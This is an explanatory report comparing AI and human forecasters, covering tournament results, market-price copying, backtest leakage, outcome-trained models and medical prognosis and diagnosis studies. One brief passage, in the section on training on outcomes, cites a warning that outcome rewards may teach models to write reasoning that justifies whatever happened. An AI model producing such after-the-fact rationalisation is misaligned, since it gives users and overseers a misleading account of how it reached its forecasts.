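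Numerical questions may have suited the bots best. In spring they scored 3.47 on questions that asked for a number, such as the average price of petrol in April, but −2.51 on yes-or-no questions and −5.02 on multiple choice. This is consistent with Good Judgment's view of data-heavy questions. Metaculus warns against reading much into the differences, which is fair given that there were only nine multiple-choice questions. A year earlier the bots had done badly on all three types.

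When *Not So Fast* appeared, Good Judgment could still praise Metaculus for keeping its human baselines fresh and cite Metaculus's report that the Pros had won every quarterly contest "by a large margin". The spring analysis, which Metaculus published in September, no longer showed that margin. The comparison with a fresh baseline therefore supports the same conclusion as the comparison with the frozen one. It addresses the complaint about people working alone, because the Pros confer, but not the complaint about updating, because FutureEval counts only the forecast in place when each question closes.

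### Individuals against individuals

The near-tie is between teams, and single bots have done worse. In Metaculus's rankings of individual Pros and bots, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot in spring. The best bot, GreeneiBot2, came tenth and another bot came eleventh, both ahead of the last Pro. In summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten.

Each Pro in this contest could read nine colleagues' forecasts before settling on their own, so even a single Pro had some of the benefit of a team. The bots worked separately and gained more from pooling. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Large teams did worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, because pooling cancels errors only when the added members are good.

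The ranking also uses total scores, so it favours entrants that answer every question and partly measures whether their programs kept running. The bot Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.16 points a question in spring, which would have put it fifth, but it answered only 71 of the 99 questions and finished fifteenth. With so few answers, its average is very uncertain.

Most of the leading bots are elaborate systems built around language models, and plain models have fallen behind them. Each season Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which run one news search and put one short prompt to a model five times. The best of these placed second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, fourteenth of 134 that autumn, and eighteenth of 173 in spring 2026. It isn't clear that expensive engineering explains the gap, since hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots in spring 2026. Alexander estimates that general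 models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems and would match top humans by the end of 2026, but no tournament has yet confirmed this.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is the forecasting site's most popular contest for humans. Bots may enter but can't win prizes. An agent from the company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Cup. In the summer Cup, a bot called laertes led on 20 August, shortly before the end, with 661 points to the best human's 621. Bots held five of the top ten places. These results come from *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with Preseen, but wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters and has since changed position. The fall Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

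Alexander cites the Cup as evidence that AI now equals or beats top human performance. It is weaker evidence than FutureEval, because finishing above most volunteers, who put in whatever time they have, is easier than beating ten selected professionals who share notes. De Neufville compares the Cup results to exhibition matches. Still, the simple bots that Metaculus enters as a baseline placed 37th, 23rd and 33rd in three Cups, so the field is strong enough to beat a plain model comfortably.

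The Cup gives some idea of how the bots get their results. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election returns in Amharic from the electoral board's files, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. De Neufville estimates that an AI can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week. If he is right, bots can do the full analysis that human forecasters often lack time for, and some of what looked like judgment in the best humans was a substitute for that analysis. Good Judgment's point about updating is also less reassuring for human forecasters, because a program can revise a forecast every time there is news, which people find tedious.

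### How far ahead, and about what

These contests mainly cover the next few weeks or months. The spring FutureEval questions, for example, resolved between January and May of the same year. A tie over that range is weak evidence about five-year forecasts, where human experts have the poorest record. It also doesn't cover conditional questions ("if this happens, will that?"), on which AI systems did significantly worse when the institute tested them in about 2025. Good Judgment has proposed a new contest with continual updating, a range of time horizons and questions chosen by people who have decisions to make, and has invited interested parties to respond.

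AI forecasters that match the best humans can also share their mistakes. Alexander writes that both top human and top AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5 per cent chance that by the end of the year AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, and AI did solve one. Both groups would have scored about the same on that question in a tournament.

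## How much forecasting accuracy comes from market prices, data lookup and reasoning

Two forecasters can get the same score even if one weighs the evidence well and the other looks up a long data series or repeats the odds from a betting site. Only the first skill is likely to help with a question that has no market and little data.

### Copying the market price

ForecastBench gives entrants to its main leaderboard a recent market price with each market question. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better on these questions than any other model, including several newer ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. The model gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts differed from the price by a median of half a percentage point.

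Copying the market price works because it combines what many traders know, and traders who are wrong lose money. But one line of code could copy the price, so a forecaster who sees it and matches it has shown almost no judgment of its own. Matching the market without seeing the price is much harder, since the forecaster has to find or work out about as much as the traders did. A forecaster who sees the price and beats it must have added newer information or interpreted the existing information better.

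Dominus tested whether any of 527 ForecastBench entries had beaten the market. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price, and none was reliably more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. Each would have passed the usual 5 per cent threshold if it had been the only entry tested (p = 0.004 and 0.017). The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 on their 57 resolved market questions, against the market's 0.100. Dominus thinks it fair to read these two entries' results without the correction, because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. That is reasonable for the superforecasters but less so for Cassi, which got attention because it led the table.

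The test was also slightly harder than it sounds, because Dominus compared the entries with the market price on the forecasting deadline. That price was more accurate than the ones in the prompts, which were ten days old by then. Copying the old price unchanged would score 70.9 on the Brier Index, and about a quarter of the 273 leaderboard entries scored higher. Some may have done so just by looking up the current price.

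The market price improves a simple model's forecasts more than anything else in the prompt. The institute runs its own basic models, which have no search, on the same questions with and without the price. Without it they scored 51.5, barely better than answering 50 per cent every time. With it they scored 68.1, which is still lower than they would have scored by repeating the price unchanged.

In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) compared forecasting systems with a baseline that uses no language model. For market questions, the baseline repeats the market price. For dataset questions, it gives the share of similar past questions that resolved "yes". It scored 69.9 on 400 past ForecastBench questions. Cassi's system and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored slightly higher, but neither lead was significant. Murphy's own agent beat the baseline by 3.4 points, but its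 advantage was clear only on dataset questions, where it could fetch the relevant numbers. The 200 market questions were too few to rule out a modest advantage on those as well.

### The Federal Reserve test

In July 2026 the Financial Times compared an AI forecasting system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, whose forecasters took part in the comparison, the AI only matched the market. Its written explanations suggest this was because it relied on market prices. For the April 2026 meeting it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", and a week before the September 2025 meeting it started from the betting site Polymarket and a tool based on futures prices. The newspaper concluded that the system couldn't yet tell where the market was wrong.

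Before that September meeting, the superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100 per cent. The market price implied a chance in the low 90s, and the AI's forecast was below 90 per cent before it rose. The superforecasters were right, but their advantage was small, since a forecast of 92 per cent adds only 0.0064 to the Brier score when the event happens. If the Fed had held rates, a forecast of 100 per cent would have received the worst possible score.

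The Fed schedules eight rate decisions a year, so the test covers little more than a dozen, and few of them were hard to predict. Fortune (2026) describes a study of earlier Fed forecasts in which the betting site Kalshi made no errors and other forecasters made one, over an unusually large cut in September 2024. An earlier Financial Times analysis, summarised in Good Judgment's *Featured > Alternative data*, gives the superforecasters a somewhat better record against the market. It found them 30 per cent more accurate on average than futures prices in 2024 and 2025. This is some evidence that people saw things the market missed, and there is no comparable evidence for the AI.

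### What each part of a scaffold adds

The Forecasting Research Institute has outlined how Cassi's scaffold works. To forecast whether Nigeria's university staff would hold a national strike of at least a week in late 2025, a scaffold of this kind first has a model write narrower questions, such as how often past warning strikes grew into full ones and whether talks were under way. It turns these into search queries and discards outdated or irrelevant pages. Several models then forecast from the remaining pages, and another model combines their work into one probability.

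In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested the parts of a similar system, which they built at the hedge fund Bridgewater. Ten agents research the question separately, each choosing its next search based on the results of the last one. A supervisor model looks for disagreements among the agents and runs more searches to settle them. It replaces the agents' average only when it is highly confident in its correction. The last step, Platt scaling, moves the forecast away from 50 per cent, because language models tend to give forecasts too close to it. The system multiplies the log odds by √3, which turns 60 per cent into 67 and 80 per cent into 92.

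| Version of the system | Brier score on 498 ForecastBench questions |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Three searches chosen in advance | 0.1174 |
| Adaptive search, one agent | 0.1182 |
| Adaptive search, average of ten agents | 0.1140 |
| The same, with the supervisor | 0.1125 |
| Average of ten agents, with Platt scaling | 0.1076 |
| Superforecaster median | 0.1110 |

Search and Platt scaling helped most. Without the scaling, the system would have finished slightly behind the superforecasters. Alur and colleagues also applied the scaling to the superforecasters' forecasts and report that the system stayed ahead. It isn't clear that the supervisor matters much, since the full system and a plain average with Platt scaling have the same reported score, 0.1076.

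These gains depend on the model and the set-up. When Murphy tried a supervisor of this kind, it did worse than simple averaging. Platt scaling gave no clear overall gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Having Gemini keep a running summary of the evidence and its current probability estimate raised its Brier Index by 3.0 points, but the same change didn't help GPT-5.4.

Search can partly replace the market price. On 76 ForecastBench market questions, the model in Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.116 (lower is better) with neither search nor the price, and 0.103 with the price alone. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored better, at 0.096. The model scored 0.085 with search alone and 0.075 with both, about level with the superforecasters' 0.074. If those scores are sound, the system did much more than copy the price.

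*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (2026), by Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch, tested how well models find evidence separately from how well they weigh it. In October 2025 the researchers saved about 10,000 web pages for each of 1,417 questions, so that models could do research later without seeing anything newer. When each model did its own research, Claude Opus 4.6 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.131 to 0.143. When all the models worked from the same prepared summaries, Gemini won by 0.141 to 0.153. So Opus's lead came from finding better evidence, and it seems to have been worse than Gemini at turning a fixed set of facts into a probability.

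Liptay and colleagues had expert human forecasters read 130 of Opus's worst forecasts. The experts thought most were good forecasts with unlucky outcomes, but found serious reasoning errors in 24. Many of the errors were about what leaders wanted and whether they would do what they said. Opus put the chance of the Nigerian strike at 72 per cent, relying heavily on a union president's statement that there would be "no going back". At the same press conference, the union had said it would meet later to decide when to begin an indefinite strike, which Liptay and colleagues read as a sign that it had not yet committed itself. A more elaborate system, which took account of progress in the talks between the two sides, gave 30 per cent. No strike of that length took place.

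Some superforecasters surveyed by Good Judgment expected AI to be weak on geopolitical questions where data is sparse and context matters. The 24 errors fit that view, but they don't show that people would have made fewer, because the experts reviewed the forecasts without making their own.

### How backtests leak answers

Alur and colleagues claimed in 2025 that their system had matched the superforecasters, well before results from live tournaments suggested the same. They based the claim on a backtest, so it depends on how well they kept the system from finding the answers. This is hard to do because even a harmless search can reveal an answer. For example, a model asked to forecast, as of July 2024, whether Alphabet's share price will reach $190 by December might search for Google's share price and find a page updated after the price reached that level.

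Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65 per cent of search results contained information from after the forecast date. Because a forecast draws on many results, leaks can affect a much larger share of questions. If leaks were spread evenly and a system read 30 results per question, it would encounter at least one leak on 39 per cent of questions. The true effect should be smaller, because leaks probably cluster on certain questions and many reveal little.

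To measure the effect of leakage, they had another model flag suspicious results. Removing everything it flagged changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. But people who checked 502 samples by hand found 25 leaks, 9 of which the model had missed, and removing the flagged results leaves leaks like those in place. Leakage probably doesn't explain most of the system's accuracy, but the system's lead over the superforecasters was only 0.0034, and a few undetected leaks could account for that.

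The choice of questions can also leak answers into a backtest. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, describe how this happens with questions that ask whether something will occur by a certain date. If researchers collect resolved questions in June, a question about whether a minister will resign by December can be in the set only if the minister has already resigned. A model that learns to answer "yes" to such questions will appear to forecast well. Turtel and colleagues therefore tested only on questions originally due to close before they assembled the data.

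The remaining source of leaks is the model's own training data, which saved web pages can't prevent. When Liptay and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data runs to January 2026, it appeared to use information that nobody had in October 2025.

Alur and colleagues ran one live test, in August 2025. They collected forecasts on open betting markets every night for a week, and 64 of the markets had closed by 26 August. Their system, which couldn't see the prices, scored 0.100 and the market scored 0.111. They say 64 questions are too few to tell which was more accurate, and no superforecasters took part. The system relied heavily on current news. Without search it scored 0.361, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50 per cent.

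On a larger backtest of 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets, the system scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111, where lower is better. A weighted average of the two, with one third of the weight on the system and two thirds on the market, scored 0.106. This suggests that the system's forecasts contained information that the market price did not reflect. Leaked answers would produce the same result, though, so the finding needs a live test with many more than 64 questions.

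### Training on what happened

Developers can also train a model directly on outcomes, letting it reason freely and rewarding it according to what happened. One practical reason to do so, according to *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), is that detailed and correct examples of forecasting reasoning are hard to obtain, so the model has little to imitate.

In an early example from 2025, Turtel and colleagues trained a small model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions in date order, each with news headlines from before the forecast date. The reward was the negative Brier score. After further training on 100,000 computer-generated questions, and with seven forecasts combined for each question, the model's Brier score improved from 0.215 to 0.190. This was better than OpenAI's much larger o1 (0.202) but worse than the market (0.151).

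Rewards from single events are noisy, and a common training method made the model very overconfident. The model gave a probability of zero that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times in a press appearance. In this method, the model answers each question several times. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the difference by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance, and the model answers 0.7 once and 1.0 once.

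| Outcome | Reward for 0.7 | Reward for 1.0 | Signal for 1.0 without dividing | Signal for 1.0 after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens (70%) | −0.09 | 0 | +0.045 | +1 |
| Event does not happen (30%) | −0.49 | −1 | −0.255 | −1 |
| Average | −0.21 | −0.30 | −0.045 | +0.4 |

Dividing rewards by their spread makes a small win count as much as a large loss, so training pushes the model towards certainty. When Turtel and colleagues removed the division, the share of forecasts below 10 or above 90 per cent fell from 39 to 8 per cent.

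Later work has extended the method. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) report that training on outcomes improved a 32-billion-parameter model's Brier score by 27 per cent and halved its calibration error, putting it ahead of a model seven times its size. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that asks a model about future events, stores its reasoning and updates it once the outcomes are known. Three models trained this way improved over successive rounds. The outcomes can't leak to the model because they haven't happened yet, but each update has to wait until they do.

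Outcome training may mainly teach a model to use evidence. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which outcome training raised a model's forecasting score by 7 points when the model had research to read, and by only 3 when it didn't. Afifi and colleagues also rewarded a small model for forecasts based on searches it chose. The average gap between its stated probabilities and the actual frequencies fell from 18.5 percentage points to 12.8.

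They also report that their model beat every leading model they tested, including Claude Opus 4.5, on 265 questions with market prices hidden. It scored 0.254 and Opus scored 0.256, where lower is better, so both did slightly worse than someone who answers 50 per cent to every question. The market scored 0.189. Seeing the market price improved each model's score by between 0.04 and 0.075, several times as much as the training did. The questions were hard ones that the market had not settled, and the models could run only three searches on each, so they might do better with freer access to the web.

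Outcome-trained models have a skill that isn't imitation alone, since their training didn't use anyone's forecasts as the target, but so far the skill looks modest. In Murphy's backtest, an outcome-trained model from Turtel's company scored slightly below the baseline with no language model, though the gap could be chance. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, also warns that rewarding a model for a single outcome may teach it to produce reasoning that justifies whatever happened, even when the outcome was a fluke.

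### Trading profits

An AI that can identify where markets are wrong should be able to make money. At a conference in 2026, one founder told Scott Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another said his company was beating the stock market by 25 per cent. Alexander reported both claims on Astral Codex Ten and believes them, but says the second might be luck.

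Such reports have a selection problem, because people whose bots lost money don't usually publicise it. This matters less for larger gains. If 100 funds had no skill and each had a 10 per cent chance of beating the market by 25 per cent, about ten would do so by luck. Turning $35 into $2 million is a 57,000-fold gain. A gambler making fair bets has at most a one in 57,000 chance of that, so luck is a poor explanation if the account is accurate.

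But an AI can be good at trading without having good judgment about the future. Alexander notes that it can search hundreds of small markets a week for prices that are clearly out of date, which people could also correct if they had the time. The founder with the $2 million didn't expect to repeat that result, because his AI had already taken the easy money.

A trader can profit while forecasting less accurately than the market. Suppose an event has a 65 per cent chance of happening, the market price implies 60 per cent and a model forecasts 90. The model profits on average by paying 60 cents for a share with an expected value of 65 cents, but its expected Brier score is 0.29, worse than the market's 0.23. In a simulation, Turtel and colleagues' 2025 model was much less accurate than Polymarket overall, yet it would have earned $52 by betting one share on each of 1,265 questions, compared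 with $39 for o1. If the bets were independent, chance would typically move such a total by about $14, so the profit was probably not all luck, but the lead over o1 could have been.

Tournaments are better evidence than founders' accounts because their rankings include the entrants who did badly. Preseen, the company behind the $2 million claim, also entered Metaculus's finance tournament, Market Pulse, and its bot finished ahead of every human entrant.

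## Prognosis and treatment choices scored against what happened to patients

A doctor who tells a patient to expect about six more months of life is making a forecast, but without the feedback that helps tournament forecasters improve. The outcome may not be known for months or years, and by then the patient has often moved to another ward, a hospice or home, so the doctor may never learn what happened. Treatment also changes the outcome. If a doctor expects a patient to die and orders intensive care, the patient's survival could mean that the forecast was wrong or that the treatment worked. If the doctor stops treatment instead, the forecast may help to cause the death it predicted. Doctors therefore get worse feedback on prognosis than on diagnosis, which a scan or an operation can often settle within days.

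Hoesseini, Offerman and colleagues (2020) write in *Physicians’ clinical prediction of survival in head and neck cancer patients* that physicians are often reluctant to discuss prognosis, partly because they fear being wrong. It is easy to be wrong about the patients in this study, who had incurable head and neck cancer. Such patients live five months on average, but some die within weeks and others live more than three years.

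### How well doctors predict survival

*The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* covers 1,833 people with incurable cancer who had recently entered palliative care. Doctors and nurses agreed on a prediction of whether each patient would live for days, weeks, or months or longer, and they were right 61.9 per cent of the time. When doctors predicted death within a week, they were right in 77 per cent of cases, but they predicted only 37 per cent of the deaths that happened within a week.

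Doctors do worse when they have to name a length of time. The review *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer* summarises Amano's 2016 study of 2,036 Japanese patients, which counted an estimate as accurate if it was within about a third of the actual survival time. In that study, 35 per cent of estimates were accurate and 45 per cent were too long. *Non-curative care options for patients with advanced-stage head and neck cancer* reports that estimates were even less accurate in a study by Hoesseini and colleagues, where 18 per cent were accurate and 59 per cent were too optimistic.

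Doctors are sometimes too pessimistic about survival. In *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer*, they underestimated survival for 87 of 200 patients and overestimated it for 46. Those 46 had reported more pain, fatigue and breathlessness than the others, so the doctors may have given too little weight to patients' own reports.

It may be easier to rank patients by how long they will live than to predict when each will die. The Japanese estimates had a correlation of 0.69 with actual survival, although most were wrong by more than a third. But in an American study of 222 patients in the same review, doctors' predictions of death within 30 days had an AUC of 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Doctors' accuracy varies so much between groups of patients that a fair comparison with models requires both to judge the same patients.

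### Doctors and a model on the same patients

Few studies have scored language models and human experts against what happened to patients. One is *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026), on a complication that can starve the brain of blood in the two weeks after an aneurysm bursts. GPT-5.5 and two intensive care specialists estimated each patient's risk from the first day's records, then with data from day 3 added, then day 5. A separate panel, which did not see the predictions, decided who had developed the complication. The panel could classify 201 of the 216 patients, and 60 of those had the complication.

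| Data available | GPT-5.5, AUC | GPT-5.5 limited to four risk bands | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.703 | 0.666 | 0.724 | 0.712 |
| Days 1 and 3 | 0.709 | 0.688 | 0.728 | 0.724 |
| Days 1, 3 and 5 | 0.747 | 0.724 | 0.764 | 0.738 |

Ay and colleagues decided in advance to call the model "non-inferior" if they could rule out an AUC more than 0.10 below a specialist's. The model passed at every stage. That margin is generous, because an AUC of 0.71 is only 0.21 better than guessing. The model gave exact percentages, but the specialists had to choose one of four risk bands, which produces ties and tends to lower the AUC. When limited to the same bands, the model scored below both specialists at every stage and failed the non-inferiority test on day 1.

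The model's apparent improvement by day 5 was mostly an artefact, because 16 patients already had signs of the complication by then and some of the later data reflected it. Without those patients, the model's AUC was 0.71 at both the first and last stages. It never significantly beat an established score for early brain swelling, which had an AUC of 0.716 using only the admission scan.

The model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated on day 1 and somewhat too high by day 5. Its Brier score was between 0.183 and 0.189, modestly better than the 0.21 from assigning every patient the average risk of 30 per cent. It was less likely than the specialists to label a patient who later developed the complication "low risk", but only because it used the label less. It labelled 30.5 per cent of the patients who did not develop the complication low risk, compared with about 53 per cent for the specialists.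 Its stated confidence was almost useless for predicting accuracy, averaging about 74 per cent when it was right and 73 per cent when it was wrong.

*Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine*, a review, describes an older comparison in which Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 which patients on high-flow oxygen would need a breathing tube within 48 hours. GPT-4's AUC of 0.82 was similar to the specialists' and well above the 0.66 of doctors from other fields. Inserting a breathing tube is itself a medical decision, so the model may partly have been predicting what doctors would do.

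Both comparisons concern events within two weeks, so feedback comes about as quickly as it can for a prognosis. The recent studies described below, on cancer survival, readmission and death after discharge, compare language models with trained statistical models, and none tested doctors on the same patients. Human comparisons are also scarce in other medical AI. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*, a review of systems that read brain scans, found that only 14.3 per cent of prediction studies included one.

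### Good rankings, poor probabilities

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, discharge summaries from patients across 11 kinds of cancer. They asked it to predict who would die within 90 days. In 16 per cent of the 5,666 test records, the patient did die in that time.

| What the model received | AUC | Predicted to die | Accuracy |
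|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, first wording of the question | 0.828 | 69% | 46.9% |
| Summary, second wording | 0.858 | 36% | 75.1% |
| Summary and five random past patients | 0.809 | 18% | 82.7% |
| Summary and five similar past patients | 0.818 | 18% | 82.8% |
| Second wording, with the cut-off fitted to past outcomes | 0.858 | 9% | 86.5% |
| No model: predict that everyone survives | 0.5 | 0% | 83.6% |

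The model ranked patients by risk of death about as well as text classifiers trained on the hospital's own records, without being shown any outcomes. Its yes-or-no answers were much worse, predicting two to four times as many deaths as occurred, depending on the question's wording.

Showing the model similar past patients raised its accuracy, but probably not by giving it something like clinical experience, because random patients helped just as much and swapping the outcomes among the similar patients made no detectable difference. The examples made the model predict death less often, but its ranking of patients got worse. They also improved its Brier score from 0.227 to 0.144 (lower is better), but predicting the average death rate for each patient's cancer would score about 0.13.

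Newer and larger models have a related problem over longer periods. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on estimating survival from short descriptions of patients with five types of cancer, and compared it with models trained on patients from the same two groups of hospitals. For lung cancer in one group, GPT-5.6's average error was 2.35 years, against 2.16 for the trained model. For prostate cancer, GPT-5.6 had the smaller error, 5.52 years against 6.58. For every cancer in both groups, it was worse than the trained model at predicting which of two patients would die first. GPT-5.6 also failed a calibration test for most of the cancers, though the paper is inconsistent about whether it passed for two of them in one group.

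GPT-5.6 underestimated survival by more as the horizon lengthened, and Qwen3-8B also predicted too many deaths. Palliative care doctors tend to overestimate survival. If doctors and models also erred in opposite directions on the same patients, averaging their estimates might cancel some of the error.

Language models have done worst on tables of raw hospital data. In *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested how well GPT-4 predicted which patients would leave hospital or move to intensive care within 24 hours. Its AUCs were 0.63 for discharge and 0.60 for intensive care, against 0.85 and 0.89 for locally trained models. On the intensive care task, the older GPT-3.5 ranked patients barely better than chance but had a much better Brier score than GPT-4, 0.06 against 0.22. This is probably because few patients went to intensive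 care and GPT-3.5 gave almost everyone a low risk.

These models are old, but trained models have stayed ahead in most later tests. *REACT-LLM* (2025) compared 15 language models with trained models on seven clinical predictions, and a language model did better on only one measure for one task. In *Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Model for Multimodal Electronic Health Record–Based Risk Prediction*, language models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified fewer than 30 per cent of the patients who were readmitted within 30 days. A trained system identified 79 per cent, but only about one in eight of the patients it flagged were readmitted. Zhan and colleagues' results show that a model may miss many patients because of a badly placed cut-off as well as poor ranking.

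There are exceptions. *Bio-Inspired Artificial Intelligence Multimorbidity Score for Human–Machine Clinical Risk Stratification* reports that a risk score derived with a language model ranked pairs of participants in a large British health study correctly 81.0 per cent of the time, against 77.8 per cent for the best trained model. *Applications of generative artificial intelligence in outcome prediction in intensive care medicine* reports that GPT-4 also matched standard scores at predicting death after cardiac arrest, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.83. GPT-4's 16 inputs came from those same scores, so it may have done little more than reproduce them.

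### The severe pneumonia study

In Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), *Comparing the performance of radiomics, nomograms, machine learning, and large language models*, the main result for language models is an AUC of 0.78, but no language model earned it alone. The researchers had five models estimate the chance of death within 28 days for 599 patients with severe pneumonia. They then combined each estimate with one from a neural network trained on the patients' clinical data and lung scans:

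final risk = *G* × network's estimate + (1 − *G*) × language model's estimate

Here *G* is a weight between 0 and 1 that a second network sets for each patient. The ChatGPT version reached 0.78. Traditional bedside scores, which did not include the detailed scan data, reached 0.62 to 0.70. Without a language model, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, reached 0.90, and a regression model that used the scans reached 0.92.

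At the cut-off Lin and colleagues used, the ChatGPT version classified 76 of 120 test patients correctly. Predicting the more common outcome for every patient would have been correct for 78. The comparison with XGBoost is also doubtful, because the two models seem to have been tested on different patients. XGBoost's published error rates imply 29 deaths among 120 patients, whereas the patients in the ChatGPT test split 78 to 42 between the two outcomes.

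### Treatment advice and the liver cancer registry

Treatment advice is even harder to score, because nobody sees how the patient would have fared on a different treatment. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment*, used records of 13,614 Koreans diagnosed with liver cancer between 2008 and 2020. They gave ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 each patient's data and the guidelines of the time, and asked for the best treatment. For 27 to 33 per cent of patients, the models' choices matched the treatment doctors had given.

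Early-stage cancer patients whose treatment matched ChatGPT's advice died at about three quarters of the rate of those whose treatment didn't (hazard ratio 0.74). In advanced cancer, patients whose treatment matched the advice died at 1.65 times the rate of the others. The pattern was the same for the other two models' advice.

The registry can't show that doctors should follow the models in early cancer or ignore them in advanced cancer, because the doctors' own choices determined which patients' treatment matched the models' recommendations. In early cancer, the models often recommended surgery, and doctors tended to choose something gentler when the liver was weak. The mismatched patients were older and had poorer liver function from the start. In advanced cancer, the models mostly recommended drugs or supportive care. The matched patients had weaker livers than the mismatched, and the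 cancer had spread beyond the liver in 62 per cent of them, against 24 per cent of the mismatched.

Suppose surgery and a gentler treatment work equally well, and a model recommends surgery for 1,000 patients. Doctors operate on the 500 with strong livers, of whom 80 per cent survive five years, and give the gentler treatment to the other 500, of whom 60 per cent survive. Survival is then 20 percentage points higher among patients whose treatment matched the model's recommendation, even though operating on all 1,000 would have saved no more lives. If surgery is instead more dangerous than the gentler treatment for people with weak livers, following the model's recommendation would have killed some of them.

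Yang and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could measure, and the pattern remained. But the registry did not record the tumour's exact position, its closeness to blood vessels or what the patient wanted, all of which can affect a doctor's choice. Among patients who received the same treatment, those whose treatment matched the model's advice did not consistently live longer. The researchers describe their findings as associations, not evidence that the advice works. Showing that it works would take a trial that randomly assigned patients to follow the model's advice or not.

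### When graders score the prognosis instead

Medical studies of language models usually score them against reference answers or graders' opinions, and only a minority report calibration, according to the review *Large language models in healthcare*. In Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026), *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, the best model agreed with a panel of cardiologists about the heart risk of 30 invented patients more closely than practising clinicians did. The panel applied a published guideline, so the test measured how well the models and clinicians followed that guideline. Because the patients were invented, nobody could check the risk ratings against actual heart attacks.

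Using real patients doesn't show whether a prognosis was right unless someone checks what happened to them. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, had DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 write ward-round records for 256 people with acute poisoning. Three senior emergency doctors graded these and the original records without knowing who had written them. On the prognosis section, DeepSeek averaged 4.73 out of 5, GPT-5.1 4.65 and the physicians 4.39.

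The graders judged whether the writer gave reasons, identified risk factors and made a sensible prediction. They could give full marks to a paragraph that listed a large dose, late arrival and failing kidneys and then predicted a poor outcome, even if the patient went home well two days later. A higher rating therefore does not show that a prediction was more accurate. The models' records also left out more than twice as many relevant facts as the physicians' did, including changes in vital signs, and in several cases DeepSeek rated the poisoning as more severe than it was. All the patients had entered hospital at least ten months before the models wrote about them, so Zhu and colleagues could have compared the predictions with the patients' outcomes in hospital.

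## Diagnosis on recorded and simulated cases

Diagnosis is easier to score than prognosis because the answer is often already in the patient's file. Researchers take a case with a documented final diagnosis, hide the diagnosis, and give the rest to a language model and to physicians. Most researchers ask for a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, and check whether it includes the documented diagnosis. The method depends on the documented diagnosis being right, and one confirmed by biopsy is much more reliable than a doctor's untested opinion.

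Takita and colleagues pooled 83 studies from before mid-2024 in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI and physicians* (2025). The models diagnosed correctly 52 per cent of the time. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from physicians' overall, but it was significantly worse than expert physicians'. The review is now mainly of historical interest because it stops just before OpenAI released o1, an early model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

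### Written cases

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested o1 in six experiments. Five used written cases, and for these the researchers took the physicians' scores from earlier studies.

The first experiment used 143 clinicopathological conferences from the New England Journal of Medicine, difficult cases on which researchers have tested diagnostic software since the 1950s. A preview version of o1 included the correct diagnosis in its list in 78.3 per cent of cases and put it first in 52 per cent. Counting diagnoses that were only close or potentially helpful raises the first figure to 97.9 per cent. The model chose the right next test in 87.5 per cent of the 136 cases where the question applied. On 101 of the cases, it beat physicians from an earlier study. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a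 comment in Nature Medicine, reports that those physicians had the right answer among their top ten in 44.4 per cent of a larger set of 302 cases.

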